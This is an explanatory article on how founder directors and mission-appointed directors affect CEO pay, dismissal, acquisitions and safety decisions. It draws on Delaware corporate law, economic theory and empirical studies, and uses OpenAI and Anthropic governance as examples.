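# How founders and mission-appointed directors affect executive pay, dismissals, strategy and AI safety decisions

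## What boards decide and how a founder or a mission gets a seat

A board of directors is a small group that holds final authority over a company. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose a chief executive officer (CEO), and the CEO hires the staff and runs the business. Most directors of a large listed company have careers elsewhere, meet a few times a year and own little of the company's stock.

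Some boards also include directors with a stronger attachment to the company or its mission. A founder who has handed over the CEO's job may keep a board seat, a large block of shares and firm views about what the company is for. A charity or trust may have the right to appoint directors who answer for a purpose other than profit. Researchers have long studied whether such directors affect what a company pays its CEO, when it dismisses the CEO and which strategy it follows. The question now also matters for AI developers, because at both OpenAI and Anthropic a body with a public mission has power over who sits on the board.

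### The work of a board

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law supplies most of the relevant rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do, and nearly all boards do the latter. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, lists long-term plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions, and notes that some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes principles of corporate governance, says the board guides strategy and budgets, selects and, when necessary, replaces the CEO, aligns executive pay with the company's long-term interests, oversees large acquisitions and reviews how the company manages risk. Some countries divide the work between a supervisory board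 of non-executives and a management board of executives, whose members the supervisory board usually appoints.

Unless the company's own rules differ, a majority of directors must attend a Delaware board meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore hold a meeting and three of them can pass a motion. A lone founder or mission appointee can argue and ask questions but needs other directors' votes to decide anything. Many countries also require or recommend that a committee made up mostly or wholly of independent directors handle executive pay, so a founder who only recently stepped down as CEO may not have a seat on the committee that works out the amounts.

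Management runs the company day to day and holds most of the information about it. Directors see what executives bring them and whatever else they think to ask for. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, although the State of Delaware expects directors to read those reports critically. At an AI developer, employees train and test a model, and the board learns the test results from executives unless it has arranged another channel.

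In *Why do boards exist?*, Burkart, Miglietta and Ostergaard (2023) treat monitoring management and mediation as inseparable halves of a board's job. Mediation matters a good deal when the people with a claim on the company want different things from it.

### Votes, profits and duties

An ordinary share usually carries two kinds of rights. Control rights are the power to vote, to appoint and remove directors, or to veto a decision. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits or on the value of its shares. A person with 5% of the ordinary shares has 5% of each.

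Companies can separate voting power from the right to profits, usually through a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder owns 10 of every 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes while each of the public's 90 carries one. The founder then casts 100 of every 190 votes, a majority, with a tenth of the profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes shares that separate the two more completely. The company's Class N shares, mainly for strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no economic rights.

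A founder may use extra votes to keep a comfortable position or to protect an idea of what the company should become. Adams and Ferreira (2026) argue in *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* that researchers have focused on the first motive and neglected the second. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart because both can lead the founder to cast the same vote.

All directors, however they got their seats, owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors from putting their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had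 no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh the interests of employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). The OECD principles ask directors nominated by one shareholder to treat all shareholders even-handedly, and warn against a board that acts as an assembly of delegates. So in a conventional company, a director whom a charity picked for devotion to its cause cannot simply vote for that cause at the stockholders' expense.

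The public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company form that relaxes this constraint. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

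The law allows only limited enforcement of the balancing duty of directors at a public benefit corporation (PBC). A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The company's stated public benefit does not create a duty to members of the public. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

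Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). A PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders complained that the directors who negotiated the deal had not properly tested the market. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, and dismissed the claims.

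The public benefit corporation (PBC) form therefore lets a board put safety or some other purpose ahead of profit, but gives it little reason to do so. When Anthropic announced its own governance arrangements, it acknowledged that PBC status makes it lawful for directors to balance these aims but does not make them answerable to the public, because stockholders still hold the rights to elect, remove and sue them. On this view, the choice of directors matters more than the wording of their duty.

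### Three routes to a seat

The most familiar way for a founder to get a seat is to keep shares and stay on the board. Bill Gates, for example, chaired Microsoft's board from 2000 to 2014 while Steve Ballmer was CEO. *Corporate Governance When Founders Are Directors* (Li and Srinivasan, 2011) defines a founder-director firm as one where the founder sits on the board and the CEO is neither the founder nor a member of the founder's family. It distinguishes these firms from founder-CEO firms, where the founder still runs the business. A founder-director firm typically has a commercial CEO, an executive whom the board hired and judges mainly by the firm's financial results. The founder usually owns enough stock to gain or lose money along with the other shareholders.

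A foundation may instead own the company, or enough of its votes to elect the board. Such a body is called an industrial foundation, and it is self-governing and usually charitable. The best-known example is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. The foundation has cash-flow rights, since it receives dividends and spends them on its purposes. The directors it elects do not share in that money and may have little of their own at stake.

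A company can also hand over board seats without handing over ownership. The Delaware Code allows a company's charter to give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, who need not own stock themselves. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore create a share that has power over the board but no claim on profits, and give it to a trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds one such share and uses it to elect four of the seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, also has a special right to appoint directors, but it owns a substantial stake in the business, so it partly resembles a foundation owner.

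A mission-holding director is one appointed by, or legally answerable to, a body with a purpose other than shareholder return, such as a foundation or a trust. A founder with shares does not count as one, however strongly he or she feels about the company's purpose.

| Route to the seat | Who appoints directors | Who profits | Who can dismiss the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder stays on with shares | Voting shareholders, often with the founder's block weighing heavily | All shareholders, including the founder | The board, where the founder is one voice among several |
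| Foundation owns the company | The foundation, through its votes | The foundation and any other shareholders | The board; the foundation can replace directors |
| Trust or nonprofit elects directors by special right | The trust or nonprofit for its seats, other voting shareholders for the rest | Mainly the other shareholders | The board; the trust or nonprofit can replace its own appointees |

The last column has the same answer in every row. Owners and trustees do not ordinarily dismiss a CEO, though press accounts of "who controls" a company often blur this. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concluded that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no direct power to dismiss the CEO. If the sitting directors are unwilling, the trust has to remove some of them, elect others and wait for the new board to vote. The new directors would owe the company the same duties as the old ones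 and could reach the same conclusion.

### What researchers measure

Statistical studies of whether a director makes a difference mostly measure a few outcomes involving the CEO and acquisitions. The definitions in Li and Srinivasan are representative.

Pay level is what the company awards the CEO in a year, including salary, bonus and the estimated value of new stock options. It leaves out gains and losses on shares the CEO already holds. Pay-for-performance sensitivity, which includes those gains and losses, is the change in the CEO's pay and wealth for each $1,000 change in the company's market value. A CEO who owns half a percent of the shares gains $5 from the shares alone when the company's value rises by $1,000. Sensitivity can therefore depend much more on how much stock the CEO holds than on any bonus formula, and a CEO with low annual pay can have high sensitivity.

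Forced turnover is the departure of a CEO whom the board pushed out. Boards rarely say outright that they dismissed a CEO, so researchers have to infer it. Li and Srinivasan count a departure as forced if press reports indicate that the CEO was fired, or left over performance problems or differences with the board. They count it as normal if, for instance, the CEO was at least 60, fell ill, took another post, or announced retirement at least six months ahead. They exclude departures caused by a merger or spin-off. The method is sensible, but it depends on what journalists managed to learn, so the departure of a 61-year-old CEO whom the board quietly pushed out will count as normal.

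Turnover-performance sensitivity is how much more likely a CEO is to be forced out when the company does badly. In an invented example, boards force out 2% of CEOs a year at the best-performing tenth of companies and 7% at the worst-performing tenth, a gap of five percentage points. A wider gap suggests that boards react more strongly to poor results. A board that dismisses many CEOs regardless of results would have high turnover but low sensitivity.

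Researchers usually judge an acquisition by the buyer's stock return over the three days around the announcement. Li and Srinivasan use this measure for completed purchases of American companies for at least $1 million in which the buyer sought at least half of the target. A positive return means that investors liked the deal when they heard of it, but it doesn't show that the deal worked out.

None of these yardsticks captures what people hope for from a mission-holding director at an AI developer. The outcome to measure there is a safety-relevant decision, meaning a decision to delay, limit or stop the training or release of a system, to change a safety policy, or to replace a leader because of safety concerns. Such a decision has no market price, and outsiders usually learn of it only if the company discloses it or somebody leaks it. It is even harder to tell whether a director caused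 it. When a company holds back a model, its executives may have decided to do so before any director raised the matter, and if directors objected and lost, there may be no public record of it.

### Whom the statistics describe

Most of the statistical evidence concerns founders who own stock and oversee a hired CEO. The roles are roughly reversed at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two AI developers with the best-known mission arrangements. Their CEOs, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei respectively, are co-founders, while the directors responsible for the mission are outsiders who did not build the company they oversee.

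Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders also has more than 240 million Class A shares, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Their joint Class F share gives them a majority of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not elect, as The Standard noted in *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The CEO and his co-founders therefore have the long experience and personal fortune in the company that a founder-director would have when monitoring the CEO.

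Altman and Amodei also differ from the usual commercial CEO because both helped found organisations with a declared public purpose. If one of them disagrees with a director responsible for the mission, they may be disagreeing about what the mission requires rather than whether to put it ahead of money.

A regression on founder-director firms can at best show how a founder who owns stock affects a hired manager. Applying the result to directors appointed by trustees requires assuming that neither owning stock nor having founded the company matters, yet these are two of the main reasons to expect a founder to be an unusual director. Foundation-owned companies are a closer comparison because their directors may also own little stock, but many of these companies, like the founder-director firms, have a hired manager as CEO.

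## What theory and surveys of directors predict

Economists have modelled why owners monitor managers, how managers gain power over boards, and how pay affects managers' effort. Each of these models applies in part to a founder or a trust's appointee on a board, but no standard model describes either one. Together, the models predict that a founder with shares and a director appointed to protect safety will often press the CEO to make different decisions. They also give several reasons why neither might influence the CEO.

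### Reasons to watch the CEO, and the CEO's means of resisting

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen distinguish managing a decision, which means proposing it and carrying it out, from controlling it, which means approving it and checking the results. One person can safely do both if they also bear the financial consequences, as a shopkeeper does. When managers spend other people's money, somebody else should control their decisions. That person needs to know the business, but much of the useful knowledge is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detail that is hard to pass from one person to another.

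On this account, a founder-director should monitor more closely than other directors and act faster when results are poor, because they have money at risk and years of experience in the company. A trust's appointee has neither, which suggests weaker monitoring. But Fama and Jensen also considered nonprofits, which have boards but no owners. They argued that nonprofit directors are often donors who serve without pay, and that their continuing gifts of money or time assure other donors that they take the job seriously. A trust's appointee might likewise work hard out of conviction or concern for reputation, but would still lack a founder's knowledge of the business.

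The CEO also has some say over who joins the board. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach model a board and a CEO who bargain over pay and new directors. A CEO who has performed better than any likely replacement can use their value to the company to get directors who will monitor less. In the model, the board therefore becomes less independent when the CEO succeeds and regains power after poor results. One rough measure of this loss of independence is co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the current CEO took office.

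A founder who was on the board before the CEO arrived is not co-opted in this sense. If a trust has its own right to appoint directors, the CEO cannot bargain over those seats, which is probably the best theoretical argument for giving the trust that right. The CEO can still bargain over the remaining seats and try to persuade the trustees to choose directors friendly to the CEO.

### Information and real authority

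In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira model a board that depends on the CEO for information. The board both advises the CEO and monitors the CEO's choices. A CEO who tells the directors more gets better advice but is also easier to overrule. If the directors are keen to intervene, the CEO may tell them less, which makes them worse at both advising and monitoring. Shareholders are therefore sometimes better off with a friendlier board, because the CEO will tell it more.

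This result is a problem for mission-appointed directors, because the more determined they seem to block a release, the less they may hear about it beforehand. Founders are less affected, because old colleagues will often talk to them without going through the CEO. One possible remedy is to separate advising from monitoring, as countries with both a supervisory board and a management board partly do. A CEO could then take advice from one group without giving the other information it might use against the CEO.

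The mathematical model in Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority usually goes to whoever has the information. A board and a CEO fit the model's roles of principal and agent well.

Suppose that the board must choose among several projects, some of them disastrous, so that it would rather do nothing than choose blindly. Let *E* be the probability that the board finds out for itself which project suits its aims best, and *e* the probability that the CEO finds out which one suits the CEO. Let *α* be the probability that the CEO's favourite is also the board's. An informed board picks its own favourite. If only the CEO is informed, the board accepts the CEO's proposal, as long as *α* is high enough to make that better than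 doing nothing. If its favourite project is worth *B* to the board and other projects are worth nothing to it, the board can expect

*EB + (1 − E)eαB*.

Even when the board has all the formal authority, the CEO effectively decides with probability *(1 − E)e*, where *E* is the probability that the board investigates a question for itself and *e* is the probability that the CEO is informed. If *E* is 10% and *e* is 90%, the CEO effectively decides 81% of the time, the board decides 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to act.

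Directors can raise *E* by commissioning their own tests or talking to the staff who run them. But Aghion and Tirole point out that a CEO who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. A board worried about catastrophe may be more willing to accept that drawback than one that mainly wants growth.

### Pay for revenue and effort on safety

Directors can also disagree about what the CEO should be paid for. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Tying pay strongly to a measurable task raises effort on it and, if the tasks compete for time, reduces effort on the others. For example, teachers paid by test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. A flat salary may therefore be best, even if the employer can measure one task perfectly.

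A hypothetical CEO divides ten half-days a week between winning revenue and working on safety. Each weekly half-day on revenue brings in $10 million a year, of which $6.5 million is profit. The first weekly half-day on safety prevents $20 million of expected harm a year, the second $18 million, and so on down to $2 million for the tenth. The company bears half of any harm through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public bears the other half.

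The board can't measure safety work, but the CEO cares about it. She would give up $100,000 of bonus to do the first half-day of it, $90,000 to do the next, and so on down to $10,000. With a bonus of 0.35% of the revenue she wins, a half-day on revenue earns her $35,000. The first seven half-days of safety work are each worth more to her than that, so she does those and spends three on revenue. If the board raises the bonus to 0.65%, a half-day on revenue earns her $65,000, and she cuts safety work to the four half-days that are still worth more to her.

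| Bonus rate on revenue | Half-days on revenue | Half-days on safety | Profit minus the company's share of harm | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 3 | 7 | $13.5 million | $6 million |
| 0.65% | 6 | 4 | $18 million | $21 million |
| 1.05% | 10 | 0 | $10 million | $55 million |

These results leave out the CEO's own pay, which is small by comparison. A founder who cares only about the value of the shares should favour the 0.65% bonus, because no other division of the week is better for the company. A director who also counts the public's losses should favour 0.35%, which produces a gain of $7.5 million after all harm, whereas 0.65% produces a net loss of $3 million. Neither wants 1.05%, because the company bears enough of the harm that neglecting safety entirely is against its interests. So two equally diligent directors with the same facts can vote for different contracts.

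Tying pay to safety could bring them closer together. If the board could verify safety work and paid the CEO $30,000 for each half-day of it, the CEO would do seven half-days even with the 0.65% revenue bonus. In practice, a board can count completed tests more easily than it can measure avoided harm. A CEO paid for completed tests may then neglect the parts of safety that nobody counts, which would repeat the multitask problem within safety work.

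The example assumes that revenue and safety compete for the CEO's time. If customers pay more for a safer product, a revenue bonus can increase both kinds of work. Shares differ from a revenue bonus because a CEO who owns them bears part of the company's losses from harm. With a 2% stake and no bonus, the CEO in the example would spend six half-days on safety. As her stake grows, her financial interest increasingly outweighs her own concern for safety, and her choice approaches the four half-days that shareholders prefer. A board can do little to change this by adjusting the bonus, which matters for founder-CEOs with very large holdings.

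A founder also may not want the CEO's pay to depend strongly on performance. Strong incentives partly substitute for supervision, so a founder who can judge the CEO's work directly may be content with a good salary and close supervision. Theory doesn't establish which consideration is larger, so answering that requires pay records from firms with founders as directors.

### Four conditions for changing a decision

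These models imply that directors change a decision only if four conditions hold. The first is that they want something different from what management wants. In the pay example, the safety-minded director does, because he takes harm to the public into account. If the CEO does too, the director's vote may change nothing.

Directors also need information early enough to act on it, because some decisions are hard to undo. A board that learns of a worrying test result after the company has released the system can no longer delay the release. Adams and Ferreira's model explains why a CEO might withhold information, and Aghion and Tirole's explains why a board without it tends to approve what the CEO proposes.

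Mission-appointed directors also need enough votes, or a veto, to affect these decisions. They may not have enough votes, because in Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model a successful CEO can gradually fill the board with allies. Appointment rights help, but a trust that elects a majority of the board can still lose a vote if one of its appointees disagrees with the others.

Finally, they must be able to uphold their decision and get it carried out. A board can pass a resolution and then have to withdraw it, or executives can carry it out slowly and half-heartedly. The bargaining model is relevant here too, because a CEO whom the company cannot easily replace has power that doesn't come from the voting rules.

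All four conditions must hold at once, so influence is less likely than any one of them. If each held 70% of the time when the earlier ones did, all four would hold only about 24% of the time. But directors may not need to vote to have influence. A CEO who expects the board to know about a plan, object to it and prevail may drop it before the meeting, and the minutes then won't show the directors' influence.

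### When a threat to dismiss the CEO is empty

A board enforces its decisions mainly through its power to dismiss the CEO. How effective that power is depends on what would happen right after a dismissal. Suppose mission-holding directors have a majority and threaten to dismiss the CEO unless she delays a release. She has to judge whether they would carry out the threat.

In a hypothetical case, the directors score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves the mission. A delay under the current CEO scores 100, and a release under her scores 60. Dismissing her scores 90 if the staff stay and her successor delays the release, because the change takes some time and loses some goodwill. It scores 20 if most of the staff follow her to a competitor and release the same system there.

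If the probability of this exodus is *p*, the expected score of a dismissal is *90(1 − p) + 20p*, or *90 − 70p*. Giving way scores 60, so the directors prefer dismissal only if *p* is below three-sevenths, or about 43%. If *p* is 20%, dismissal has an expected score of 76, so the threat is credible, and a CEO who understands this will delay the release and keep her job. If *p* is 70%, the expected score is 41, so the directors would do better to give way, even though their legal powers are the same. The CEO can work this out too, so she goes ahead with the release.

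Employees' decisions to leave depend partly on what they expect their colleagues to do. Suppose an employee's shares will be worth $3 million if most colleagues stay and $500,000 if most leave, while a competitor offers a package worth $2 million. The employee does better by doing what most colleagues do. A public letter signed by most of the staff, or an investor's offer to hire all of them, can therefore make even fairly contented employees ready to leave. Investors can add pressure if the company needs their next payment to buy computing power. OpenAI's directors faced a threat of this kind in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

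Directors can prepare for this by finding a successor whom the staff respect, keeping enough cash to survive an investor's withdrawal, and preparing an explanation that employees will find convincing. They may also fear an exodus less if they think that no competitor could build the system soon. They might then score the loss of the staff at 65 rather than 20, which would make dismissal better than giving way whatever the value of *p*. This is an uncomfortable view for a company's directors to hold, but if they sincerely hold it, their threat of dismissal is credible.

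When a board dismisses the CEO, a founder-director has an advantage because they can step in as interim CEO and give people a reason to stay. Where the CEO is a founder, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, the person with that advantage is the one the board might want to dismiss.

### What directors say they would decide

Everything so far assumes that directors can want different things. If law and professional habit made them all think alike, it would matter little who appointed them. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking directors to decide hypothetical cases.

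Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, surveyed the resident directors, CEOs and deputy CEOs of all 288 Swedish companies publicly traded in 2005. They received answers from 502 directors (37%) and 126 CEOs and deputies (30%), which are high response rates for people in such jobs. Sweden is a useful setting because unions there appoint some directors, who owe the company the same legal duties as other directors. The respondents included 127 of these employee representatives.

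The survey presented disguised versions of real court cases in which a gain for shareholders meant a loss for somebody else. One was based on the Chicago Cubs baseball club, whose board gave up income by refusing to install lights for night games, partly to spare the neighbourhood. Another was based on a British newspaper publisher that was winding up its business and wanted to pay its employees more than the law required. A third was based on Henry Ford's wish to use his company's large surplus to benefit customers. The cases offered no compromise that would suit both sides. Respondents rated their agreement with a pro-shareholder option and an opposing option, each on a six-point scale.

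Adams and colleagues also asked which of two statements of philosophy directors would put on the company's website, one about shareholders alone and one about several groups. They averaged the answers into an index of what they call shareholderism, a general tendency to put shareholders first. (They left out a further case about creditors, because the answers to it did not move with the rest.)

A separate questionnaire measured the respondents' personal values. Directors who gave more weight to power, achievement and independent thought tended to favour shareholders, while those who gave more weight to universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tended to favour the other groups. These four values alone accounted for 21% of the variation in the index. The effects were more modest after controlling for board role, age, gender and experience. A difference of one standard deviation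 in any one value then corresponded to roughly a tenth of a point on the six-point index.

Employee representatives differed far more, scoring about a point lower than regular directors, other things being equal. In the newspaper case, regular directors rated the shareholders' option just over 5 on average and the employees' option about 2.3, while employee representatives rated them 2.6 and 4.8. But in the cases about customers and the community, employee representatives also sided with shareholders, though by a smaller margin than regular directors did. A director chosen to represent one group may therefore defend that group firmly and others only weakly. The survey can't separate the effect of holding the role from the effect of whom the unions choose, but a trust that appoints safety-minded directors gets both.

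Respondents who owned shares in a company on whose board they sat did not answer detectably differently from those who did not. This is weak evidence about founders, because the data recorded only whether a director held shares, not how many, and the companies in the cases were hypothetical, so no respondent's own money was at stake.

Directors favored a broader philosophy in the website question than in their decisions on the cases. Regular directors and CEOs rated the shareholder-only philosophy at about 3 and the broader one at nearly 4, but they mostly sided with shareholders in the cases where shareholders' interests conflicted with another group's. Adams and colleagues mention a similar preference for broad language in a study of 100 large American companies' websites, 64 of which endorsed the well-being of all stakeholders, while only 10 endorsed a purely shareholder view.

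Even the case answers are hypothetical, given without a CEO in the room, colleagues to persuade or staff threatening to resign. Real votes are hard to study because board minutes rarely record how individuals voted. The survey is evidence for the first of the four conditions, that directors want different things, but it did not test the other three.

*Shareholderism around the World* (Adams and Licht, 2025) reports a larger international survey that can be used to check whether the Swedish results hold elsewhere. Adams and Licht wrote to 80,800 directors of companies in 23 countries and received 1,109 responses, about 1.4%. They collected the data in 2012, and 42% of the respondents served on American boards. They used much the same cases as the Swedish survey and added one about creditors, in which a shareholder-approved buyout would have reduced the quality of the company's bonds. Very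 few directors took an extreme pro-shareholder position.

Directors' values again predicted their answers. A director one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of concern for others over power and achievement scored about 0.2 points lower on the shareholderism index, a little over a quarter of the index's standard deviation. The fullest statistical model explained only about 15% of the variation among directors. Values accounted for 55% of that explained portion, or roughly 8% of the total variation, which was more than law, culture or demographic traits contributed.

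The low response rate adds to the doubt. Adams and Licht found that characteristics of a director's country did little to predict who responded, but they could not know the values of those who did not respond.

Directors in common-law countries such as the United States, which many scholars regard as friendlier to shareholders, did not give reliably more pro-shareholder answers than directors elsewhere. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholderism Around the World* (2025), a summary by the same two researchers, concludes that rewriting directors' duties may have limited effect. This is consistent with the doubt about how much public benefit status can do by itself. However, the comparison was weak because about 90% of respondents served in common-law countries. Some narrower legal measures, such as the strength of creditors' rights, were also associated with different answers.

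Directors' visible traits did not predict their choices well. Women favoured shareholders more than men did in the international survey, but less than men did in Sweden. Directors who had grown up outside their company's home country favoured other stakeholders slightly more, by about a tenth of a point. Trustees would probably learn more about how a candidate would act on safety by asking about specific hard cases than by reading a biography. The Swedish results suggest choosing cases where safety would hurt shareholders, since directors' support for a broad purpose weakened when shareholders stood to lose from it.

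## Founder directors and the pay, dismissal and acquisitions of hired CEOs

In theory, a founder-director might want a hired CEO's pay to depend strongly on results, or might rely on close supervision instead. Company records can help settle the question because they show what boards did.

Li and Srinivasan used such records to compare founder-director firms with other large American companies. They started from a study by Belen Villalonga and Raphael Amit (2006), who found that large family companies had higher valuations when the founder chaired the board and a hired CEO ran the business. Villalonga and Amit concluded that a founder's skills are almost as valuable to a company when the founder is chair as when the founder is CEO. Li and Srinivasan wanted to know which board decisions might explain the higher valuations.

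### The companies

Li and Srinivasan's sample covers 11,686 company-years (each is one company observed for one year) from 1996 to 2004. A founder sat on the board under a hired CEO in about 12% of them, and a founder was still CEO in another 13%. Li and Srinivasan identified founders from directors' biographies and business-press lists, and also counted as a founder whoever was CEO when the company began.

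Founder-director firms differed from companies with no active founder in ways that could themselves affect pay and dismissals. They were on average 31 years old rather than 66, spent more on research relative to sales, carried less debt and had more volatile share prices. Their boards had about nine members rather than ten, and 53% of their directors were independent, compared with 67% at the other companies. The two groups had similar market values.

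Comparing averages would mix the founder's influence with all these differences. Li and Srinivasan therefore used regressions to estimate how much an outcome differs between companies with and without a founder-director when other recorded characteristics are held equal. Their controls included the company's size, age, industry, risk and performance; the board's size, independence and shareholdings; and the CEO's age, years in office and own shares.

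In this study, investors valued founder-director firms more highly than companies with no active founder. Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts, averaged 2.61 at founder-director firms and 1.83 at the others. The controls reduced the gap to 0.30, which is still substantial. For companies whose founder was still CEO, the controls removed the advantage altogether, although earlier studies with fewer controls had found one.

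### Pay

In the first pay regression, pay-for-performance sensitivity was higher when a founder was on the board. For each $1,000 change in market value, the CEO gained or lost about $7.44 at companies with a founder director and about $5.20 at companies with no active founder.

A few CEOs own so much stock that they could dominate an average, so Li and Srinivasan estimated the effect on the median CEO. They reached the same conclusion with other methods. But the published estimate is implausibly precise for data on executives' wealth. A t-statistic measures how far a result stands out from statistical noise, and researchers usually treat anything above 2 as significant. The estimate's t-statistic is about 50, and one control variable in the same regression has a t-statistic above 1,000. The true margin of error is probably much wider, though this doesn't mean that there is no effect.

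In the second regression, CEOs of founder-director firms received about 7% less annual pay than otherwise similar CEOs. That is $329,000 at the sample's average pay of $4.7 million, or about $175,000 at the median of $2.5 million.

The raw averages for annual pay were $4.77 million at founder-director firms and $4.66 million at companies with no active founder, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimated cut appears only after adding controls, so it is relative to what similar companies usually pay and depends on having chosen the right controls. One questionable control is the CEO's share of the top five executives' total pay, which itself depends on the CEO pay that Li and Srinivasan were trying to explain. That share was smaller at founder-director firms, so if founders hold down the CEO's pay relative to other executives' pay, this control would hide some of their influence.

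These CEOs accepted lower annual pay along with more financial risk, which is odd because executives normally want to be paid more for taking risk. Li and Srinivasan interpret the combination as a sign of good governance, because they think other boards overpay and boards with founders do so less. But when gains on shares and options are included, these CEOs averaged $20.5 million a year, compared with $12.5 million for CEOs at companies with no active founder. Some may have accepted a modest annual award because they already held stock in a young company that they expected to grow.

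### Dismissal

Each year, boards forced out 5.88% of CEOs at founder-director companies, 2.69% at companies with no active founder, and 2.02% at companies where the founder was still CEO.

The dismissal regression estimates turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how the probability of forced turnover changes with the company's stock return over the preceding year, relative to its industry. The key estimate is −0.057, meaning that for each fall of 100 percentage points in the relative return, the probability of dismissal rose by 5.7 percentage points more at founder-director firms than elsewhere.

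A fall of 100 points is extreme, so Li and Srinivasan worked out the effect across the range that the companies actually covered. A company near the top, at the 95th percentile, beat its industry by 80 percentage points. One near the bottom, at the 5th percentile, trailed by 65 points. The difference is 1.45 when written as a decimal, and

*0.057 × 1.45 ≈ 0.083*.

Falling from the top to the bottom therefore raised the probability of dismissal by 8.3 percentage points more when a founder sat on the board. For example, if the fall added 2 points to a CEO's risk at a company without a founder on the board, it would add about 10 points at a company with one. The difference is large compared with the average rate of forced turnover in this regression, which was 3.1% a year.

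The calculation treats the effect as a straight line, which is only an approximation. Boards hardly ever dismiss a CEO whose company has just beaten its industry by 80 points, and a founder can't push that probability below zero. Most of the extra risk must therefore fall on CEOs with poor returns. After controlling for performance and the other variables, the difference in dismissal rates is 0.3 points and not statistically significant, so a hired CEO with average results faced about the same risk of dismissal whether or not a founder was on the board.

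When deciding whether to dismiss a CEO, founder-director firms reacted more strongly than other firms to a poor share price, but not to poor accounting profits. They were also not detectably more likely to dismiss a CEO when the whole industry did badly, which suggests that they weren't simply quicker to blame the CEO for bad luck.

The estimate is based on a small number of dismissals. The sample contains 330 forced departures, and the published percentages imply that about 80 were at founder-director firms. The regression uses only about half of the company-years because data on the others were incomplete. A few dozen cases are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely.

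### Acquisitions and attendance

Founder-director firms that bought another company had three-day stock returns 1.29 percentage points higher than similar buyers with no active founder. For a buyer worth $6.7 billion, the average in the sample, that is about $86 million. As with annual pay, the gap appears only with the controls. The raw averages were 0.19% for founder-director firms and 0.12% for firms with no active founder. However, these averages cover 3,504 acquisitions, while the regression covers only the 1,734 with complete data.

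Li and Srinivasan found no detectable difference between companies with founder directors and other companies in the number or size of their acquisitions, how often they bought outside their own line of business, the premiums they paid or their use of cash. Founders may have improved acquisitions by picking better targets in ways that these measures miss, or investors may have given a company with a founder on the board the benefit of the doubt.

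Li and Srinivasan's last comparison uses meeting attendance to measure the effort of directors other than the founder. American companies must name any director who attended fewer than 75% of board and committee meetings. On average, about 2% of directors fell below that threshold, and in the regression the rate was about two percentage points lower at founder-director firms. Companies whose founder was still CEO showed no such difference. Founder directors may encourage their colleagues to attend, or may be good at recruiting people who would attend anyway.

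### Founders and other former CEOs

A founder who stays on the board knows the company, owns a large share of it and is personally attached to it, and any of these might matter. To separate them, Li and Srinivasan looked at former CEOs who were not founders but still sat on the board. These directors also know the company well. Some also owned a large stake, defined as more than the median founder-director held.

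If knowledge and money explain the results, boards with such a former CEO should resemble boards with a founder. The table gives Li and Srinivasan's estimates for each kind of board, compared with similar companies that had neither type of director.

| Outcome | Founder-director | Former CEO with a large stake |
|---|---|---|
| Change in CEO's pay and wealth per $1,000 of market value | $2.24 higher | $0.08 lower |
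| CEO's annual pay | about 7% lower | about 14% lower |
| Forced turnover at a given level of performance | no significant difference | about 1.6 points higher |
| Extra rise in dismissal risk from top to bottom stock returns | 8.3 points | close to zero |
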